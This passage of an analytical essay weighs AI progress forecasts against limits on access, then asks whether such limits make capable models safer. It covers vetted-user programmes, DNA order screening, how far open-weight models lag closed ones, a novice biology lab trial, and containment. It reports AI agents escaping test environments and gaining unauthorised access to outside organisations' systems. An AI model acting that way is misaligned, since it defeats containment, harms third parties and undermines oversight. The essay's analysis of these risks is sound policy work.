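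| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| Effects on GDP and employment by now | Nothing large (most forecasters) | Nothing large |

The worst forecast was about mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

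Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he forecast progress between the faster trend and the older one. He also underrated small improvements at the bottom of a scale, where going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Forecasters of adoption can easily make the second mistake too. On the fast path in the example, adoption rises by seven percentage points in the first year. A straight-line forecast from that year would give 27% after three years, while adoption on the fast path reaches 50%.

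### Does the scorecard count against access limits?

This is strong evidence against the predictions that capability would stall and that customers wouldn't pay. Forecasts of slow impact can no longer assume that the models will stay weak.

The scored forecasts in Todd's list count less against the view that access limits AI's impact, partly because most of them hardly test it. A benchmark comes with everything the model needs, and a subscription requires only a payment card. The list has no forecast about approved medicines, shared hospital records or how long a bank takes to let an agent into its systems, where access should matter most. The correct forecast about GDP and jobs is only weak evidence for this view, since almost everybody made it, including people who expect explosive growth later.

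A better test is to compare the errors within one person's forecasts. Todd greatly underestimated capability but may have overestimated revenue. His median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, and in the autumn the two largest together stood at roughly $115 billion. If models improved faster than he expected and sales didn't, each step in capability brought in less money than he had assumed. Slow uptake would explain that, but so would benchmarks that exaggerate how useful the models are, or gains in skills that few people would subscribe for, such as advanced mathematics. Todd says he made some of these forecasts in a hurry, and revenue may still end up within the range he gave.

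*AI 2027* shows the opposite pattern. Progress across its predictions has been slower overall than it forecast, yet the largest company earned 1.7 times as much as predicted. Customers evidently spent more on less advanced models than expected, which is some evidence against the view that slow uptake is the main obstacle.

The two records therefore support different conclusions, and both use revenue, which measures impact only roughly. A hundred billion dollars is about a third of 1% of annual US output. Revenue on that scale can double several times while only programmers and a few other groups use agents heavily. Forecasters should respond to Todd's scorecard by expecting capability gains and early sales sooner. The scorecard gives them little reason to change the delay or the ceiling they assume for slower parts of the economy, unless they based those on weaker models.

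### One forecast for each field

A single estimate of AI's impact on the whole economy hides most of the differences between fields and tasks. Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to help more in biology, which has plenty of data, than in parts of physics where researchers have few anomalies to work from. They also expect it to help more with designing things than with finding new questions.

Suppose that agents become able to do three kinds of work on the same day. They could double the output of programmers, raise the output of insurance claims departments by half, and double the share of new drugs that succeed in trials. The other inputs below are made up, but they reflect the kinds of obstacles in each field:

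| Field | Delay | Half adopt after | Gain at full use | Gain after 5 years | Gain after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | None | 2 years | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Insurance claims | 1 year, for legal and security review | 6 years | 50% | 14% | 41% |
| New medicines | 8 years, for safety tests, trials and approval | 3 years | 100% | 0% | 27% |

Drug companies adopt the agents twice as fast as insurers here, but patients see no benefit for five years. The eight-year lag is fixed, so the medicines approved in year ten reflect how many companies were using the agents in year two. Enthusiasm can't shorten that lag, though better trials or a different approval process could.

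In mathematics, proofs would come with almost no delay, but people would take a long time to understand them, so even within a field the forecast depends on which outcome you choose. Averaging programming and medicine gives an estimate of AI's impact that is much too low for programming and too high for medicine.

### Signs that a limit is loosening

Forecasters can update these inputs if they know what to look for. The most useful evidence is a change in results that coincides with a change in access while the model stays the same. Some observations would be especially informative:

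- Small firms stop telling surveys that AI is "not applicable" to them, which would suggest that they have found problems to give it.
- Agents do almost as well in a company they have just joined as they do with instructions from its experts, which would mean that they find the missing knowledge by themselves.
- Hospitals and laboratories release old records, including failed experiments, and existing models improve at once.
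- The wait between a developer's first use of a model and the public's gets shorter, or agents spend less time waiting for a person to approve something.
- Maintainers fix far more than 4% of the software flaws that Anthropic's AI reports to them.
- Regulators accept simulated results in place of some animal or human tests, and the average time from compound to approved drug falls.
- Productivity rises in industries that neither build AI nor sell software, and the firms that use it most stop pulling away from the rest.

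Some of these could happen because models improved. For instance, a stronger agent would write better fixes for software flaws, leaving the maintainer less to do. To tell whether access or capability changed, a forecaster needs to check whether results also improve for people who keep using the old model. If they do, access has loosened. If only users of the new model gain, capability was at least part of the limit, and the forecast should give more weight to the next release date than to the next change in the rules.

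## Can limits on access make capable AI safer?

An agent that designs medicines achieves little without a laboratory, and an agent that somebody wants to misuse would probably also achieve little without the access it needs. If impact depends on access, a company or government could make a capable model safer without changing it, by limiting who may use it and what it can reach. But these limits would also hold back useful work, such as developing medicines.

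### What a restriction has to achieve

Suppose releasing a model to everyone would bring 100 units of benefit and 20 of harm, a net gain of 80. A rule that halved every kind of use would leave 50 units of benefit and 10 of harm, a net gain of 40. Restricting all uses equally is never the best choice, because free access is better if the model does more good than harm, and a complete ban is better if it does more harm than good.

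A restriction is worth having if

*hH* > *bB*

where *H* and *B* are the harm and benefit under free access, and *h* and *b* are the shares of each that the restriction prevents. Suppose a company lets only approved people use the model, which prevents 90% of the harm and 10% of the benefit. That leaves 90 units of benefit and 2 of harm, a net gain of 88, so approval is better than free access. But if attackers can do half of the blocked harm with some other model, the rule prevents only 45% of it. The net gain falls to 79, and free access would have been slightly better.

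Nobody knows *H* in practice. In biology, it may come mostly from a small chance of an enormous disaster, which could justify a restriction that inconveniences many honest researchers.

### Novices in the laboratory

How much harm a restriction in biology prevents depends partly on how much AI helps people without training. In tests that involve no lab work, AI looks very helpful. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices on biology tasks that need only a computer, and found that those with access to AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

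Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a series of tasks for eight weeks. Half could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters, and the others had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

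Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have somewhat lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. People with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). They expected 27% of the people with AI to finish and 12% of those without it.

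In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had given bad advice. The poor results may therefore not be purely a failure of access, in which the models knew enough but the novices lacked hands-on skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence that current models are safe. The organisers also provided a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial left out the obstacle of finding one, which somebody with bad intentions would face.

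### Harm needs less permission

Most patients can't get a new medicine until a regulator approves it, a factory makes it and doctors prescribe it. An attacker doesn't need approval or willing customers. Slow institutions can therefore delay the benefits of AI for years while doing little to delay some of the harms.

In software security, a repair protects people only after they install it, and maintainers already have a backlog of thousands of unfixed flaws. Attackers can exploit a flaw without waiting for maintainers to repair it or for users to install the repair. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that a freely downloadable model could exploit flaws in a web browser after the browser's developers had published the repairs but before users received them.

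Harmful uses of AI still need some kinds of access. A fraudster has to convince a victim and move the money, and someone planning a biological attack needs materials and equipment. These are good places to restrict access if honest people rarely need the same things or can easily show why they do.

### Vetting the user

A request to find the flaws in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief. A filter based only on the request must allow both or block both. A vetted-user programme also takes into account who is asking, so it can block more of the harm without losing more of the benefit.

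OpenAI began such a programme for computer security in February 2026, after its models had become able to work alone for hours or days. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) argues that this ability could help defenders find and repair flaws faster but also creates new risks. The first participants OpenAI named included large companies, software security groups and researchers, according to Tarre's *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* (2026). OpenAI's similar programme for biology is for organisations, which must describe themselves and their plans, according to its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. A capable researcher without an institution may therefore be unable to get access.

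Because attackers are rare, even a good check turns away many more honest people than dangerous ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and ten of them intend harm. A check that catches nine of the ten and rejects 5% of the others turns away about 500 honest people. Turning away that many may be justified to stop a biological attack, but not to stop nine people from defacing websites.

Restricting a model to a few users doesn't guarantee that nobody else can use it. Days after Anthropic gave a few organisations access to its Mythos model in April 2026, the company began investigating a report that an unauthorised group had gained access through a supplier's systems, according to Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*.

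### DNA orders and sensitive data

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Those that screen orders compare each one with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Unlike a restriction on a model, screening works regardless of which AI the customer used, if any. Few researchers need dangerous sequences, so for most, screening would mean little more than some paperwork and an occasional delay.

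American companies don't have to screen, according to a brief by the advocacy group ARI (2026), although the head of one large supplier says the vast majority are "good actors". Even if nine companies in ten screen voluntarily, a determined buyer can keep looking for the tenth, so screening would stop fewer than nine attacks in ten.

A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would make screening compulsory (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). Companies would also have to undergo audits and could face fines of up to $750,000 (PolicyRisk, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*). The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), which supports the bill, says many leading firms already meet such standards, so most of the new cost would fall on the firms that don't. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor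 System*, an opinion piece in The Scientist, argues that the technology must also improve, because screening is less reliable for threats that don't resemble known ones.

Governments and laboratories could also withhold sensitive biological data from AI developers. Models tend to be worse where measurements are scarce, as with antibodies, so a model trained without data on dangerous pathogens should be less useful both to attackers and to people developing vaccines against those pathogens. A compromise is to let approved researchers work with the data under supervision, much as users of the US government's Genesis Mission have to pass security checks. Neither approach can withdraw data that laboratories have already published.

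Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried something similar with hacking. It says it cut hacking data before it published its Kimi K3.1 Pro model (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, then tested the model on simulated networks and found that it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had reserved for trusted partners in June (AISI, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*). Kimi might have done even better with the missing data, but a model can probably learn much of what hacking requires from ordinary programming. Withholding data may work better in biology, where no ordinary data can replace a rare laboratory measurement.

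### Narrow permissions, and agents that got out

An agent that checks invoices only needs to read them. If the firm gives it no power to pay them, it can't send money to the wrong account, whether by mistake or because a stranger has tricked it.

The drawback of limiting access is that people have to do the work the agent isn't allowed to do, and the agent may miss information it isn't allowed to see. In the test with a fictional company, an agent allowed to read only contracts could not have found the discount that a salesperson promised during a recorded call, however capable it was.

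Permissions also have to hold when an agent acts in ways its owner didn't expect. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

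Claude was taking security tests at the time, so these weren't ordinary working conditions. Still, both companies employ specialists in containing agents, and most firms that use agents don't. Even a very reliable barrier fails eventually if agents run often enough. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping on each run, a company has a 63% chance of at least one escape in 10,000 runs. An access limit therefore needs somebody to watch for breaches and a way to stop an agent quickly when one occurs.

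### About half a year behind

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Its developer can't withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the developer can't make users install later fixes. If an open-weight model is as capable as a restricted one, an attacker has little reason to seek access to the latter.

Researchers measure how far open-weight models are behind closed ones by finding the earlier closed model that performed about as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) and Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) do this for hacking. Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) estimates the gap in general capability.

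| Estimate | What it measures | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for models released January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General capability | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, which fits these estimates.

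A few months can make a large difference in ability when models improve quickly. In July, British and American officials tested an earlier version, Kimi K3, and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

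Restricting one model may stop being useful after about half a year. Always restricting the newest models would stay useful for longer because it would keep attackers some months behind the best defenders, though attackers would still get every capability eventually. The US rule on renting chips abroad could lengthen that delay if it slows Chinese developers as much as Moonshot fears.

Governments could try to stop developers from publishing the most capable models. But the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so an American or European ban would not cover them. A ban would also sacrifice some benefits of open-weight models. AISI points out that organisations can run them without sending their data to anyone, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a surge in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America, which it links indirectly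 to open AI tools.

### What defenders do with the delay

If defenders get a flaw-finding model five months before attackers get an equally good one, they have time to repair a lot of software. A bank that takes three months to find and fix its flaws would finish in time. A hospital that takes a year would be exposed for seven months instead of twelve. A longer delay would help the hospital, but so would paying someone to speed up its repairs.

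Restricting access to a model gives defenders a head start, but this is harder to use in biology because vaccines and medicines take so long to develop. Even the exceptionally fast first mRNA vaccines for COVID took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, and most medicines take many years. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* proposes giving vetted partners advanced models to build tools that prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. A team could perhaps build better detection software within months, but a new vaccine would probably arrive long after open-weight models had caught up. That strengthens the case for measures such as DNA screening, which remain useful after another developer publishes a model.

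The main objection to giving defenders a head start is that somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. OpenAI and Anthropic choose most of the participants in their own programmes, and those participants gain an advantage over their competitors. A company could refuse a rival or a critic and call it a safety decision. Outside researchers also find it harder to check a company's claims about a model they can't use.

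Restrictions can also slow defenders, such as when the filters on Anthropic's Fable block programmers from checking their own code. Volunteer teams that maintain widely used software have fewer people to handle an application for access than a large bank does, yet a flaw in their code may expose thousands of companies.

These are good reasons to approve more users, publish the criteria and let people appeal. They are weaker reasons to abandon vetting, because unrestricted access would help attackers as soon as it helped volunteers. Approving more defenders reduces *b* in the earlier condition, and it also reduces the harm an attacker can do if those defenders repair more flaws.

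### When institutions stop being slow

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that its agent can't order dangerous materials for a chemical company because a manager has to approve every purchase. That may be true when the company first installs the agent. Later, to save time, the company lets the agent place small orders without approval, and then lets a second agent approve the large ones. The argument no longer holds, even though the model hasn't changed and nobody has broken a rule.

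Suppose a manager and a supplier each catch 80% of dangerous orders, and their mistakes are independent. Then 4% get past both. If an agent that approves everything replaces the manager, 20% get through, five times as many. The supplier may notice only that orders have increased.

Firms have a strong incentive to remove checks that make agents wait for people, because these delays are one of the main things that stop firms from getting more out of agents. Economic forecasters who wrongly assume slow adoption can correct their forecasts after the next survey, but a developer whose safety case relies on slow adoption may learn that a check is gone only after an accident.

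Evidence from the laboratory trial could become outdated in the same way. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not apply once people can combine models with tools that automate laboratory work. If self-driving laboratories became cheap to hire, a lack of practical skill would no longer stop people from doing harm, and the laboratories would have to check their customers, as DNA suppliers do.

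A safety case should state what access it assumes, and developers should review it whenever that access changes, as well as when they release a new model. A legal requirement for a human signature would last longer than a company's habit of asking for one, though a manager who signs 500 orders a day may not read them.

### Before anyone outside has access

Most access limits start to apply when a model leaves the company that made it. Vetting programmes check customers, and the voluntary US framework counts its 30 days back from the date the first outside partners get access. By then the company's own agents may have used the model for weeks or months, with access to its code and large amounts of computing power. Slow institutions also offer little protection inside the company, because an AI company has strong reasons to adopt its own models quickly.

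Some outside limits still apply, and a DNA supplier can screen an order from an AI company's biology laboratory like any other. But the main restrictions on internal agents are those the company imposes on itself, such as OpenAI's decision in August to limit where its researchers could run Astra. Such a decision immediately puts a company in a close race at a disadvantage, while much of the harm from leaving agents unrestricted would fall on people outside the company.

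The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their agents got out, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Formal investigations could begin in December 2026 and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers the incidents, and some argue that its research exemption excludes them, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If they are right, the Commission could regulate a model once it is on sale but not while its developer is still testing it.
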